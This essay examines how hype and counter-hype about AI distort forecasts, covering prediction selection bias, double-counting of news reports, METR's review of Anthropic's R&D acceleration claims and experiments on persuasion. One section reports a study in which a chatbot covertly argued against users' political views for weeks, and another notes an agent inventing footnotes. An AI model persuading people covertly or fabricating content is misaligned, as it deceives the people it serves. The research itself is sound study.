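Counter-hype claims that AI has failed or stalled, with the same gap between claim and evidence as hype. For example, within days of the Erdős affair, the Bloomberg column *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* (Olson, 2025) presented the blunder as the latest sign that OpenAI's path to superintelligent machines was "looking ever fuzzier". The column also said that the model had scraped answers off the internet and "regurgitated them as its own".

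Bloom's account supports neither statement. GPT-5 had found references, and people at OpenAI had presented them as new solutions. Bloom, whose criticism did most to discredit Weil's post, also called the model's ability to search the literature "already useful and impressive". Weil's careless post is good evidence about how far to trust his posts, but very weak evidence about what the next models will be able to do. The column would still have been counter-hype if nobody had later proved the Riemann hypothesis.

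### Who makes predictions and who hears them

Predictions about when AI will arrive come mostly from people who chose to work on it, and optimists are more likely to make that choice. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, looked for this effect in predictions collected by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. AI or AGI researchers made 29 of the 41 predictions since 2000. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* reports that researchers working specifically on AGI expected human-level AI about two decades sooner than other AI researchers did. People outside the field seemed to expect it later still, though the collection included few of them.

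AI Impacts concedes that expertise, rather than bias, might explain the gap. If so, outsiders should move towards the researchers' dates instead of discounting them. Bias and expertise could easily both contribute, since the people most excited by a field also tend to learn the most about it.

AI Impacts (2015) argues that people who expect human-level AI within a decade have more reason to speak up than people who expect it in a century, and that publishers probably prefer more alarming books. People also like to state views they think others do not share. This favours unusually late dates as well as unusually early ones, so the most vocal people may hold more extreme views in both directions than the field as a whole.

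A record of predictions can be lopsided even when the question is neutral. The inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. To pass, a machine must convince a judge that it is human. The MIRI collection included Kurzweil's prediction but omitted Kapor's prediction that no computer would pass by then.

AI Impacts gives another example, in which ten authors write books about the year 2050. Each expects human-level AI in a different decade of this century. The five who expect it before 2050 mention it, and the other five have no reason to. The median of all ten dates is 2050, but the median of the published dates is about 2025. Although every author is honest, a reader of all ten books would estimate a date 25 years too early.

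Surveys avoid some of these problems by including people who would never have volunteered a date. AI Impacts compared surveys with voluntary public statements by similar groups and found that the surveys' median dates were roughly a decade later, with differences ranging from zero to about two decades. It calls the comparison "rough and non-rigorous" and says it made no effort to control for most variables. Elsewhere it puts the difference at less than a decade. It also rejects a similar comparison by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, in which all the survey answers dated from 1973 but most of the statements were recent.

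These figures suggest that voluntary statements lean early, but they are not a sound basis for correcting a forecast made today, because they date from a time when typical forecasts lay decades away. Adding ten years to a 2026 forecast of 2029 would lengthen the predicted wait from three years to thirteen. Surveys also don't account for who enters the field, since four-fifths of the surveys AI Impacts had recorded were aimed at AI or AGI researchers.

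### What a summary leaves out

People usually shorten a finding after it is published. In February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published a survey that asked, among other things, when AI would win on ForecastBench. This benchmark compares the accuracy of AI forecasts with a 2024 baseline set by superforecasters, people selected for unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments. In an accompanying blog post, the institute called superforecasters "the most bullish group". Their median date for an AI win was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public.

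Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects that the full report gave a very different impression. Many superforecasters who expected AI to win early also thought the win would mean little. The human baseline came from a single exercise, and AI systems now answer different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Many questions concern weather, sport or financial data, where access to data matters more than judgement. Since the benchmark tests several systems every two weeks, one of them may eventually win by chance.

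Suppose there is a 2% chance in each fortnightly round that some AI system wins by luck, independently of the other rounds. Over a year of 26 rounds, the chance of at least one such win is 1 − 0.98²⁶, or about 41%. A forecaster could therefore expect the milestone soon without expecting AI to forecast better than the best people.

Good Judgment's complaint is fair but overstated. The institute did say in its blog post that the significance of the achievement "is debated", though it left out the reasons. Good Judgment also sells superforecasters' predictions, and its own article is selective in what it takes from the report. The article does include one superforecaster who thought that beating the benchmark would be very difficult for AI, which is evidence against the idea that a win would be easy and meaningless. Superforecasters still led the benchmark in early 2026, according to the article,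 but that may not be true with newer models.

Public claims can omit updates as well as caveats. People still quote METR's finding that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down, although METR announced newer data in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

It is hard to say how often the press distorts findings about AI. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 publications on public attitudes to AI, found that only 3.2% analysed news media. Survey experiments, which can test how a claim affects its readers, made up 12.4%.

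### Counting one report several times

Repetition can mislead a reader even when every article is accurate. Suppose the reader thinks there is a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that a new model can handle routine insurance claims unaided. A newspaper then reports a successful trial. If such a report is three times as likely when the model is capable as when it is not, the odds rise to 3 to 9, a probability of 25%.

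Now suppose that the reader meets the same story in five outlets and treats each one as independent evidence. The odds become

(1/9) × 3⁵ = 27

or about 96%. Yet there has still been only one trial, and the right answer is still 25%.

The mistake lies in multiplying ratios that are not independent. For two reports, A and B, the correct rule is

LR(A and B) = LR(A) × LR(B, given A)

where LR stands for likelihood ratio. If outlet B simply copies outlet A, B's story will appear whether or not the model is capable, so the last term is 1. An outlet that does some checking of its own adds a little. If four of the five outlets each spoke to one more person who had seen the trial, and that made each of their stories worth a ratio of 1.2, the reader should end at about 41%.

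The same error can make AI look worse than it is. Someone who is 90% sure that the model can do the job should drop to 75% after one report of failure whose likelihood ratio is 1/3. Counting that report five times would take them below 4%.

The coverage of the Erdős affair shows how easily this happens. Slashdot carried a reader's summary that relied on a report by The Decoder. Someone who read that item, Nusca's newsletter, the eWeek article and Olson's column would have seen four accounts of the same post by Weil, most of which also relied on Bloom's reply. They would have learned almost nothing more about GPT-5 than someone who had read only the original exchange on X.

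Repetition is useful when each repeat could expose a different mistake. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's proof and got the same result, which made a faulty computer or a false report very unlikely. But a flaw in Lean's logic could have given all of them the same wrong result, so the Lean and Mathlib communities also relied on proof checkers that different people had written in different programming languages. Two of the checkers had been formally proven unable to accept a false proof. Agreement among those programs was much stronger evidence than another dozen successful compilations would have been.

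### Doom warnings as marketing

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent only a few months at Anthropic, drew wide coverage after resigning over fears that AI would wipe out humanity. Some critics treated the coverage as free advertising. In *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, Bode (2026) argues that talk of doom helps technology companies overstate what their software can do. Bode thinks it also makes it easier to pass laws that protect those companies, distances executives from their own bad decisions, and distracts the public from concrete harms such as pollution and damage to workers.

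Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, written for the campaign group Pull the Plug, makes a similar case against "criti-hype", the use of exaggerated self-criticism to advertise a technology's power. Jones complains that journalists repeat round numbers, such as the 10% chance of human extinction given by Anthropic's Evan Hubinger, without asking what supports them. Jones considers the risk of rogue AI building bioweapons or attacking infrastructure serious, and worries that constant exaggeration will leave people unable to recognise a real emergency.

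The criticism of the press is the strongest part of this case. Readers given only the 10% figure, without the reasons for it, learn what Hubinger believes but get little help in deciding whether to agree. Jones's list of failed predictions is less persuasive because it includes only failures, so it cannot show how often such predictions fail. Among them are Bill Gates's 2004 forecast that spam would vanish within two years and Elon Musk's forecast that a person would reach Mars within ten years.

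A speaker's motive does not settle whether a claim is true, but it can affect how strong the claim is as evidence. Suppose a company would issue a warning 90% of the time if the danger were real, and 60% of the time, for publicity, if it were not. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so the warning should raise a 10% estimate that the danger is real to about 14%. If the company would warn equally often in both cases, the ratio is 1 and the estimate stays at 10%. A marketing motive can therefore make a warning worthless as evidence, but the warning should lower the estimate only if companies warn more often when the danger is absent. The same reasoning applies to critics, who also have motives.

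Motive also matters less when there is other evidence to examine. Hubinger was concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then speed up the next round. Jones wrote on 8 October that there was no evidence of it. Two weeks earlier, Bode had called the idea false, along with the claim that software had become sentient. But some evidence was already public. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) had reported in August that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code going into Anthropic's products, and that the company thought this had made its research significantly faster. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic published an estimate in late September that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of at least 1.5.

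A sceptic could reasonably have called this evidence weak because it came from the company, or said that faster research directed by humans is far from a model that improves itself. But claiming there was "none" overstated the case, which made the claim counter-hype.

Mowshowitz adds that people inside the laboratories had long said publicly that their private information pointed to rapid progress. METR examined Anthropic's internal data that autumn and found more acceleration than its own team had expected. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. On this question, the insiders' public statements were a better guide than the estimates of many outsiders who discounted them. Mowshowitz also writes that self-improvement at this speed would probably kill everyone, but a measurement of how fast research is moving cannot establish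 that separate claim.

### A company that claimed too little

Readers who assume that companies always exaggerate will sometimes adjust their estimates in the wrong direction. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how this differed from a private version that METR later read. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the main indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

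The numerical gap was tiny, but it mattered because it fell close to the threshold for dramatic acceleration in Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company reaches this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but judges it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

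METR had raised a related objection to Anthropic's previous risk report, from February. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* said the company's argument missed the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

By October 2026, most of METR's team thought that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The published part of their case rests on Anthropic's version of Epoch's benchmark index, which rose 1.9 times as fast as before. Different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed put that figure anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) opens with a summary that describes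 Anthropic as developing AI "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier, but omits both the range and the restriction to well-specified tasks.

Readers cannot check much of this themselves. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid speeding up other developers. A company has a reason to claim more than it knows if it wants to impress investors, and to disclose less if it wants to protect its methods or stay under a safety threshold. METR's review does not show which motive, if any, shaped the wording in August.

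Secrecy also affects people who ignore company statements and judge only by the products they can use. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's released models alone fit a single jump in ability followed by progress at the old rate. The scores of its unreleased models make a lasting acceleration look more likely, but the public could not consider those scores until METR published its assessment in November.

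## Experiments on reading claims about AI

An unbalanced set of claims about AI distorts people's estimates only if reading the claims changes those estimates. To measure this effect, experimenters randomly assign what people read and then compare the groups' answers. Comparing what enthusiasts and sceptics already read cannot show the size of the effect, because people choose their reading partly to suit what they already believe.

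These experiments measure forecasts and attitudes, which are easy to confuse. A forecast is an expectation about what AI will do, or when, and it can turn out to be wrong. An attitude is a view of whether AI is good or bad, or of what governments should do about it. A single reading often changes attitudes a little, but there is less evidence that it changes forecasts.

### Telling people when AI will take jobs

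In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read a short text in which experts predicted that AI could replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses. The date given was 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. The fourth group saw no date. People then estimated when AI would automate their own job and other people's, and said how worried they were and which policies they supported.

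UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that people who read about rapid progress expected automation only somewhat sooner, and the dates they read made no meaningful difference to their views. Strong anchoring should have produced a clear gap, since two of the dates were 34 years apart.

The results on worry are less clear. UC Merced reports that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, but also that imminent dates did not alarm people significantly more than distant ones, and that only the 2060 text significantly raised worry. The abstract of the article in *The Journal of Politics*, reprinted in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), clarifies that shorter timelines did not generally increase concern about job loss. Concern was higher only when the three groups who read a text were combined and compared with the control group.

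The 2060 result also does not show that distant dates frighten people more than near ones. One group can differ significantly from a control group while another narrowly misses significance, even if the two groups hardly differ from each other. Menon and Zhang suggested that 2060 may have seemed more credible, but the dates may not have differed in their effect.

They also described Americans' beliefs about automation as "stubborn". But a small change in belief can be reasonable. Readers can find experts who predict almost any date, so learning that some favour 2030 is weak evidence. Suppose a reader sees a 20% chance that AI will automate their job by 2030, and thinks such a text is 1.2 times as likely to appear if that is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, the text should raise their estimate only to 23%. With about 610 people in each group, the experiment would also probably have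 missed an effect as small as a tenth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely answers spread around their average.

None of the texts changed support for job retraining, a universal basic income or limits on automation. Zhang had found similar results in three earlier experiments. The Berkman Klein Center's *no rage against machines* (2019) quotes her finding that making people more aware of workplace automation did not increase support for policies to prepare workers for it.

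Texts that argue for a policy can have more effect. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, most of whom read an invented political statement about automation and AI. A pessimistic statement, which predicted fewer jobs and promised to protect workers, raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points. An optimistic one, which promised to promote the technology, lowered it by 2.6 points. The pessimistic statement also raised the share who mentioned job losses when explaining their view by 12.1 points, so some people may have repeated what they had just read.

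In this experiment, people who started out hopeful about the technology changed their views more after reading the pessimistic statement, and those who started out gloomy changed theirs more after the optimistic one. This fits Guess and Coppock's finding that people move towards evidence they dislike. But Battiston and colleagues asked how AI would affect employment before anyone read a statement, so we can't tell from those answers whether the statements changed forecasts. Stated intentions should also be treated with caution, since almost 43% of people said they would sign a petition about AI and about 3% did.

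In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) had people use generative AI instead of reading about it, and found a similar split between forecasts and attitudes. In their experiment with 1,041 working-age British adults, those who used the AI came to view it more favourably but did not think their jobs were at greater risk.

### Human-like wording and catastrophe articles

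Critics of AI journalism often say that phrases such as "the model thinks" lead readers to overestimate the technology. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this on 718 Americans in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They edited published articles into two versions with the same content. In a passage about language models, one version said that nobody fully understands "how they think", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". Some people read about language models, and others read about systems that recommend what to buy or watch. Another 97 people read unedited extracts from three articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Everyone answered questions before and after reading.

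The researchers reported their results as Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is the likelihood ratio for the hypothesis that there is an effect. Because an effect could be tiny or huge, researchers have to decide in advance how plausible each size is and average over the sizes. Hou and colleagues found that their conclusions about wording changed little when they halved the assumed spread of effect sizes or increased it by half.

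Unlike a conventional significance test, a Bayes factor can support the absence of an effect. A nonsignificant result could mean that there is no effect or that there was too little data to detect one. A Bayes factor near 1 means that the data provide little evidence either way, while a Bayes factor of 1/7 means that the results are seven times as probable if there is no effect as if there is one. Someone who began with even odds should then be 87.5% sure that there is no effect.

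Human-like wording made little or no difference. When results for the two technologies were combined, the evidence favoured no effect on twelve of the thirteen outcomes and was inconclusive on the other, a forecast of whether AI would match human teachers within 10 to 20 years. For language models alone, there was weak evidence that wording affected this forecast, but one weak result among thirteen is not surprising.

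The catastrophe articles did change some views. People who read them rated AI's effect on society less positively (a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change) and were less confident that testing can make AI safe (a Bayes factor of about 37). Bayes factors measure the strength of the evidence for a change rather than its size, so a very large factor can accompany a small change.

The experiment found moderate evidence that the articles did not change views on whether AI would replace human workers, with the data favouring no change by a factor of 7. But those views were measured as an average of six questions, some asking for forecasts and others for preferences. One asked whether AI would be as good as doctors at managing treatment in 10 to 20 years, and another asked whether people would prefer an AI doctor. Frightening articles might raise people's expectations of AI while making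 them want it less, and those changes would cancel out in the average. The results for the individual questions were inconclusive, so the experiment cannot rule out a change in the forecasts themselves.

The results for the catastrophe articles also lack a comparison group, since Hou and colleagues only compared the same 97 people before and after reading. The result on safety testing is less reliable than the one on AI's effect on society, because the questions about safety testing changed after the reading while the question about society stayed the same. Some of the apparent loss of confidence in safety testing could come from the new questions.

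### Arguments and headlines about AI risk

AI Impacts ran four informal polls of about 570 Americans in total, reported in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. Respondents estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or lose most of its power, read one of eleven arguments, and then estimated it again. Their answers were forecasts rather than ratings of how good or bad AI is, although nobody can check the accuracy of these forecasts soon.

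In the main poll of 500 people, the arguments raised the average estimate by about 1.3 percentage points. Roughly 100 people (20%) moved up, 75 (15%) moved down and the other 65% gave the same answer. If each person who moved had been equally likely to go up or down, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time, so the evidence that the arguments pushed estimates up is weak.

An earlier round, which listed counterarguments with each argument, had produced the opposite result, with 21 people lowering their estimates and only seven raising them. A split that uneven would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. AI Impacts compared separate rounds and didn't assign the counterarguments at random, so the rounds may have differed in other ways. Still, the same argument seems able to push forecasts up or down depending on whether counterarguments appear with it.

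People gave lower starting estimates when they chose from buttons showing ranges than when they typed a number or used a slider. One of the pollsters thought that buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers feel more acceptable. People using a slider changed their answers more often in both directions, perhaps because it is hard to select the same spot twice. A shift of 1.3 points is small compared with differences like these.

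One of the eleven arguments was a decoy. The poll presented it as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a lot to making music. People rated it the third most compelling, although it was among the worst at raising their estimates. The argument from expert opinion was the worst. A reader of the article pointed out that this argument used 5% as an example of the chance experts assign to human extinction, while the average person in the poll had started at 24%. It is sensible for people to lower their estimates after learning that experts are less worried than they are, even if the text was meant to alarm them.

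AI specialists may be harder to persuade. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) gave 111 of them one of four readings, including a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner and a news article that did not mention AGI. Beforehand, 42% agreed that AGI was "too far away to be worth worrying about". No reading significantly changed agreement with that statement or the other statements in the survey. But with fewer than 30 people per reading, the survey could have detected only a fairly large shift. The statement also combines a timeline with a judgement about what deserves worry, so someone could change their mind about the date and still give the same answer.

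Headlines are closer to what most people see. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Depending on their group, people saw five headlines, each with an opening passage, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, its present harms or its benefits. A control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that tone and political slant would not differ between the groups.

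Headlines about existential threats raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such threats by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, in both experiments that used the scale. This is some of the best evidence that brief exposure to headlines changes beliefs about what AI can do. But participants were rating how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem, so a higher rating might mean they thought AI was more powerful or that disaster was more likely. The ratings are also not estimates of AI's success rate at a stated task.

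The experiments also tested whether talk of doom distracts the public from concrete harms, as Bode and other critics charge. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign that it does. People remained more concerned about immediate problems such as bias, misinformation and job losses than about existential threats, whichever headlines they saw. In two of the experiments, people also rated how likely various outcomes were within ten years. Headlines about existential threats raised their ratings for immediate harms by 0.36 points on a ten-point scale in one experiment and 0.07 in the other.

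Neither figure was significant after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested. The correction matters because the researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if the headlines had no effect, about three of the 69 tests would come out significant at the usual 5% level.

### Presenting chatbots as companions

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that how people describe AI does matter when the whole message changes, rather than only how human-like the wording is. The researchers randomly assigned 470 Americans without special knowledge of AI to watch a video of up to five minutes, or no video. The three videos shared an introduction, a conclusion and an explanation of how language models learn from data. In between, one presented the models as machines, one as tools and one as companions. Participants then rated, on a seven-point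 scale, how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, from remembering things to feeling tired.

People who saw the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76 overall, compared with 2.40 in the other groups. They rated cognitive capacities, such as reasoning, at 5.00, compared with 4.47 in the other groups, and emotional capacities at 2.15, compared with 1.62. Ratings of bodily capacities did not differ. The overall difference remained when Chen and colleagues left out the five capacities that the companion video had mentioned, so viewers were also inferring capacities it hadn't mentioned.

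This result is compatible with Hou's. The edited articles in Hou's experiment changed individual words and kept the claims, whereas the companion video made a different claim about what a chatbot is. Participants in the two experiments also answered different questions. Someone could come to think that a model can "reason" more fully without changing their view of whether it will match a doctor in 15 years, and Chen and colleagues did not ask for forecasts.

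People who watched any of the videos were also more confident in their answers than those who watched none (averaging 4.95 versus 4.47 on a seven-point scale), although the two groups attributed similar mental capacities to the models on average. Higher confidence improves calibration only if people were underconfident before, so a short explainer can worsen someone's calibration without changing their estimate.

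Nine months later, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new people and found that the companion video affected beliefs in the same way. They also had people answer difficult factual questions with help from a fictitious chatbot. People who had seen the machine video were less likely to rely on answers that contradicted themselves. The repeat shows that the videos still worked on a public more used to chatbots, but because nobody took part twice, it cannot show that the effect lasted nine months in any one person.

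### Whether small effects add up

Almost all of these experiments measured beliefs within minutes of a single reading. People who follow AI come across hundreds of claims a year, so even a tiny effect from each claim could matter if the effects lasted and added up.

The largest test of repeated exposure concerned a different subject, universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone). In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and recruited registered voters in three American states to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to different versions. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each user's own view of basic income whenever there was a natural opening in the conversation. Everyone else used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had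 one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

The single open conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much as the eight covert weeks, which moved it by 0.034. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by 21 percentage points after the open conversation and by 1 point after the covert weeks, though the 1-point shift is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Weekly surveys showed no clear sign of an effect growing over time.

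The experiment involved too little repetition to show that repetition has no effect. The chatbot found an opening to raise the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations. Four in ten people never encountered it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. On average, the subject came up in between two and three conversations per person, for about 54 words each time. That is roughly 100 to 160 words over eight weeks, fewer than the 212 in the single open conversation.

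Velez and colleagues looked for a stronger effect among people whose earlier chats suggested that they would give the chatbot more opportunities to persuade them. The top third had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, but only about 1.9 compared with 0.8, and were no more persuaded. Someone who reads about AI every morning is exposed to far more persuasion, and usually seeks it out.

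Whether persuasive effects accumulate also depends on how fast they fade. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented either a favourable or a balanced view of it. The favourable version initially moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations. Three weeks later the shift was 0.101, about 60% of its original size. If the effect fades at a constant rate, about 84% of it remains from one week to the next.

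A simple model shows what such a rate would imply for AI forecasts. Suppose a reader sees one alarming article a week. Each raises their estimate of some risk by x points, and a share r of the accumulated effect survives from one week to the next. After n weeks the total shift is

x(1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

which can never exceed x / (1 − r). With AI Impacts' 1.3 points for x and 0.84 for r, the shift is about 6 points after eight weeks and levels off at about 8. Without fading, a year of weekly articles would add nearly 70 points, which is hard to believe. If two articles in three are alarming and the third pushes equally hard the other way, the ceiling falls to under 3 points.

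These numbers are only an illustration. Both inputs are uncertain, they come from different subjects, and the tenth article on a theme may have less effect than the first. In the model, a lasting distortion need not grow without limit, and its size depends on how one-sided the reader's mix of articles is. The distortion would gradually disappear if that mix changed. The bias that Rabin and Schrag modelled is more dangerous, because the reader's misreading keeps adding to the error even when the news is balanced.

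An opinion about basic income is an imperfect substitute for a forecast about AI. Whether the government should pay everyone $1,500 a month is partly a question of values, and no event will prove an answer wrong. A new model or a missed deadline can prove an AI forecast wrong, which might lead readers to correct their views. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few people hold firm views on it, so they expected opinions to be easy to change. Many people who follow AI closely, however, have firm views about its future, and some have based their careers on them.

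Claims about AI could have more influence than the covert chatbot did, for other reasons too. The chatbot argued against what each person already thought, while people choosing their own news tend to pick sources that agree with them. The chatbot also had to avoid suspicion, whereas a newspaper or company can repeat a claim openly and at length. The open conversation is arguably a better guide to the effect of reading a long essay or hearing a long podcast in one sitting, but that experiment measured only the immediate effect, and participants gave the conversation their full attention.

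### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that randomly assigns people to read different claims about AI for months and then scores the accuracy of their forecasts. Without one, it is impossible to say how much prolonged exposure to hype or counter-hype makes timeline estimates less accurate, rather than just changing them.

Scoring the forecasts is essential because a claim that changes a forecast may make it more accurate. One way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Suppose an enthusiastic article raises someone's estimate that a model will pass a certain test by June from 40% to 60%. The article improves that person's score from 0.36 to 0.16 if the model passes, but worsens it from 0.16 to 0.36 if the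 model fails. A survey that records only the 20-point rise would not show whether the article made the estimate more or less accurate.

Some studies have parts of the right design:

| Study | What it has | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | Repeated AI forecasts from experts, superforecasters and the public since 2025 | Random assignment of what people read |
| Bottan and Preuss (2026), in *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* | A randomized trial that measures expectations about the labour market | Long exposure: it ran for under two weeks and concerns economic literacy |
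| *In AI We Trust?* | A 2024 survey experiment using news of AI progress | Forecasts: its subject is trust |

The most promising candidate is *Anticipating AI* (Fossett, 2026), a trial by researchers at Johns Hopkins, Harvard and Northwestern. It is registered as a study of beliefs about technological progress and decisions about what to learn, and is due to end in September 2026. The researchers have kept the design and outcomes private so that participants do not learn them. The trial may involve long exposure or a series of short surveys over 14 months.

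A suitable experiment would randomly assign people to regularly receive enthusiastic articles, dismissive articles or plain reports of test results, or to a control group that reads as usual. Everyone would give probabilities for dozens of events due within the year, such as whether any model would reach a specified score on a particular benchmark. The researchers would have to check what people read, since 40% of the covert group in the basic income experiment never saw the message. They would also need to ask for the probabilities again after the articles stopped, to see how much of the effect remained.

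Such a trial might still find little change. In one forecasting tournament, months of debate changed few minds about AI, even though the participants had good reason to listen to one another. The trial also couldn't directly score the forecasts many people care about most, such as the date of AGI. But it could show whether a year of one-sided reading makes people worse at predicting the next year of AI progress, and whether enthusiastic or dismissive reading harms their predictions more.

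## Testing a model yourself

People who trust neither the enthusiasts nor the critics can test a chatbot themselves. They can use tasks they understand, read the whole answer instead of a headline, and try a new model on the day it comes out. But in a personal trial, one person picks the questions, chooses the system, marks the answers and draws the conclusion, usually without writing anything down. Each step can make the estimate of the model's capability too high or too low.

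### Picking the prompts

In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) describes asking Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5.2, to create "the most impressive thing" that a newsletter could show its readers. The model made a video on its first attempt, and Mollick admired its creativity and judgement. The prompt suited a showcase because it let the model pick something it could do well. For the same reason, it would be a poor test of whether the model can do a specific task, such as reconciling invoices.

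Sceptics' favourite prompts, such as puzzles that older chatbots gave silly answers to, have become less informative. Mollick thinks Fable 5.2 still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks, but no longer because of simple errors or made-up facts. If he is right, a model may pass a trick question and still have the weaknesses that matter, or fail it and still be good at ordinary work.

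Suppose half of an office's letters are routine and half are delicate complaints, and a model handles 95% of the routine letters well but only 40% of the complaints. Its success rate on the office's mail is 67.5%. An enthusiast who tests nine routine letters for every complaint will see a success rate of about 90%, and a sceptic who does the reverse will see about 46%. Like Wason's students with their number puzzle, both are choosing cases that suit their theory, so even testing a thousand letters chosen the same way would not bring their estimates closer.

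The choice of tasks also affects professional comparisons. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch AI's overall benchmark index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On the software benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 led 167 to 164. A mathematician and a programmer could each test both models fairly and still disagree about which was better.

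### Choosing the system and the effort

Somebody who says "I tried AI and it couldn't do it" has tried one product at one setting. Professional testers usually work harder to bring out a model's ability. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* says its testers run each model in the strongest commercially available software for that family of models. Testers also wait longer for results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% on a computer-use test, at roughly 40 minutes per task.

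Even a patient tester can get contradictory results. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) recounts how the researcher Anson Ho asked AI agents to move a finished article from Google Docs to Substack, a newsletter platform. Claude, working through a browser extension, could copy the text only block by block, and after a restart it did worse, reading the page one screenshot at a time. ChatGPT Atlas also got stuck, but on another try it copied the whole main text and then made up the footnotes.

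If Ho had stopped after Claude's attempts, the test would have wrongly suggested that agents could not copy and paste. Stopping when the main text appeared in Substack would have wrongly suggested that they could publish an article. Both results are now ten months old, which is a long time for this kind of software.

Retrying is reasonable, but the tester has to count the retries. A model that succeeds 30% of the time has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. That is much more useful to someone who can recognise the good attempt at a glance, as a programmer with automatic tests often can, than to someone who would have to check all five by hand.

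### How little a few tries show

Three good answers in a row feel convincing. To see how much they rule out, let f be the model's failure rate on some kind of task, and assume that each try is independent. The chance of n successes in n tries is (1 − f)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of f at which that chance falls to 5%:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Result | Failure rate could be as high as |
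|---|---|
| 1 success in 1 try | 95% |
| 3 in 3 | 63% |
| 10 in 10 | 26% |
| 29 in 29 | 10% |
| 59 in 59 | 5% |

A model that failed 63% of the time would still produce three successes in a row about one time in 20. That failure rate is a worst case rather than a best guess. A person who began by treating every success rate as equally likely would estimate the model's success rate at about 80% after three successes in three tries, and 92% after ten in ten.

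The same table works for failures. Three failures in three tries are consistent with a success rate as high as 63%. Many people dismiss AI after a single failure, which is consistent with a success rate as high as 95%.

Short trials also make people disagree about the same model. A model that succeeds 90% of the time has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of failing at least once in five tries. If twenty colleagues each try it five times, about eight will see it fail and the other twelve will think it is flawless.

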